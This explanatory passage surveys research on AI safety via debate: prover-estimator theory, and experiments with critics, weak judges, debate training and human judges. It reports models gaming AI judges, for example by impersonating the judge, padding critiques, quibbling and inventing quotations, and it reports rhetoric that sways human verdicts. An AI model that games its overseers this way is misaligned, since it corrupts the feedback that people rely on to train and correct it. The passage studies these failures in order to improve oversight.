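Suppose Alice's argument consists of ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says the conclusion is false and gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because he can say that one claim is false without saying which. If Alice picks a claim at random and says 90 percent is too high, she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 the other nine times. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both players no longer helps her.

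The protocol can also put honest provers at a disadvantage, because Bob can cast doubt on a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover wins only if the prover can answer every smaller question correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

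In one example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Reversing the majority would require a quarter of those studies to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten essential steps is more fragile. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could fail up to 10 percent of the time, so ρ = 10.

Let d be the number of levels of smaller claims, and c the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The theorem gives two bounds on the prover's average payoff:

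- An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions.
- Against any prover, some estimator can keep the payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

A prover that answers more questions correctly can therefore earn more, but the difference may be tiny. With d = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so training may need a great many debates to detect it. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

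The limit on dishonest provers holds even without stability. If every argument for a correct answer is fragile, the protocol rejects the answer. This is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but it makes debate less useful for long mathematical proofs. The theorem also assumes the human's final judgment is correct. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

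In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models and tested it on long reasoning tasks with answers they could check. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

Other experiments use simpler rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model recognise a stronger model's mistakes. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a critic based on the same model could agree or disagree, while the baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

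The scores combine how well the judge recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in reviewed cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
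|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters in training because accepting them rewards bad reasoning. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it.

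Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics problems and described a minimum level of judge capability below which debate does not help.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so these results offer little support for the idea from debate theory that longer debates let judges decide harder questions. They do suggest a method that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

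### Training on the outcome of debates

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn both what is true and what sways the judge. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against each other.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied how debate training affects the answers themselves in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debates, the model being trained also wrote a critique of the solution. The solver's reward was r, the share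 of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. For comparison, they trained a model on verified answers, without a judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

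Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers, then reached a plateau that Kenton and colleagues can't explain. The improvement at the peak is only about two points. The stability afterwards matters more, because developers who lack verified answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. This behavior did not develop in the debates.

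In early runs, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance, but a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work in which debate training made answers more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

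Other results cast doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions but could get more reward by objecting, so they learned to quibble over details. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also used verified answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself, so persuading this judge of the truth was harder than knowing it.

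### People and models as judges

Debate may work differently when people are the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several models on claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, one true and one false. Each judge chose between the claims before and after reading the debate.

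| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect. At the usual .05 threshold, people and GPT-5.2 improved and the small Gemma model got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's drop just misses the threshold, so it could be due to chance. Its accuracy also fell with a single adviser, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, so debate may not be the specific cause.

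The title overstates the contrast between people and models. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement, while most of the models already knew most of the answers. People still chose the false claim more than 40 percent of the time after a debate. But a single adviser did not help them (their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent), so hearing both sides probably helped. Majority votes among small groups of people did better still, rising from 43.1 to 62.5 percent accuracy after debate.

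Irving and colleagues worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear. A result from Carro and colleagues fits that concern. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose the true claim 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent afterwards.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early emphasis on favourable facts. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong.

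That figure may overstate the danger. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, and they left the other side's statements unchanged. In a real contest, the other debater could have pointed out the fallacy or the empty jargon. The figure may also understate the danger, because the tactics followed hand-designed rules, and a model trained against human judges might find more effective ones.

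### What debate leaves unsolved

The next table compares the games on the problems that affect learning from people's judgments.

| Problem | Preference game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater selection | The result depends on whose preferences developers collect | The same for questions of value; less so for facts, if the judges can follow the arguments |
| Misreporting | Raters can gain by lying when there are three or more responses | A judge can ignore the arguments and vote for a favourite answer |
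| Reliance on one judge | The policy can exploit the judge's biases | An opponent can expose a trick, but both debaters can learn to exploit the same bias |
| Influence on the judge | Deployed models can change the preferences that later training uses | Debaters also try to change the judge's mind before each verdict |
| Truth | The payoff rewards whatever raters prefer | Finding it is the aim, and success depends on the judge and the rules |

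Debate is mainly a method for helping a judge determine what is true. If 51 percent of people want a religious reading at a public ceremony and 49 percent want a secular one, debaters can correct mistaken beliefs about either text, but they can't show whose wishes should count. A judge drawn from either group may still vote for that group's preference after an honest debate.

Debate could even make misreporting easier. Raters in a preference game have no reason to lie when comparing just two responses, but debate judges must say which side was more truthful. A judge who finds one side convincing but dislikes its conclusion therefore has a reason to lie, even with two answers. Developers can catch some of these judges by including questions with known answers, but this doesn't work for questions of value.

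Debate still needs a judge model. Irving and colleagues expected people to have too little time to judge every training debate, so they proposed training a model to predict their verdicts. The errors that arise when one model stands in for many people would therefore also apply to debate.

Influence is harder to assess, because changing the judge's mind is how debate is supposed to work. A judge who learns that a passport won't arrive in time should change their mind about a trip to Bali. But a verdict doesn't show whether information or manipulation changed the judge's mind. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters may do harm by disclosing information in the transcript that developers don't want released.

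### Using debate to label preferences

Developers could combine the two games. When self-play produces two responses to a prompt, two debaters could each defend one of them before the judge chooses. The share of judges who choose each response after the debate would replace the usual preference probability, and the rest of the preference game would stay the same. If debate convinced enough raters in the discount example, the unpenalised equilibrium policy would switch to the right answer.

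The same sensitivity makes rhetoric dangerous. Suppose 55 percent of judges would choose the correct answer after a fair debate. If more skilful rhetoric for the wrong answer cut that share by 8.6 points, to 46.4 percent, the policy would switch entirely to the wrong answer.

The payoffs would also depend on how well the debaters argue. If the debaters keep improving while the policy trains, the preference probabilities will keep changing. Developers could avoid this by keeping the debaters unchanged during each round of training. They would also have to decide which prompts to debate, since debating a matter of taste could replace people's preferences with those of the better debater.

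Another obstacle is the number of debates required. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, so debating every pair in both speaking orders takes 20 debates. If a single critique provides most of the benefit, as Elasky and colleagues found, a critic could instead comment once on each response, and those five critiques could be used in all ten comparisons.

No published experiment appears to have trained a preference game on labels from debates. Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of debate labels but did not train on them or test preference comparisons. Two other methods are similar in form. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) takes correct and incorrect responses from discussions among several models and trains on the pairs with a version of DPO. *InspireDebate* (2025) also uses DPO, but it creates pairs by scoring debate speeches, in order to train better debaters. Neither method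 trains a preference game or uses a debate to help a judge choose between two responses.

The closest evidence comes from a preliminary test in which Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions by the same model and asked which was better. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0, much as in the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool.

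Neither solution came with a critique of the other, so the test doesn't show how a preference game would do with labels from debates. Researchers could find out by training the same preference game twice on problems with known answers, once with plain comparisons and once with a critique of each response. If the critiques help, accuracy should keep rising with the win rate for longer.
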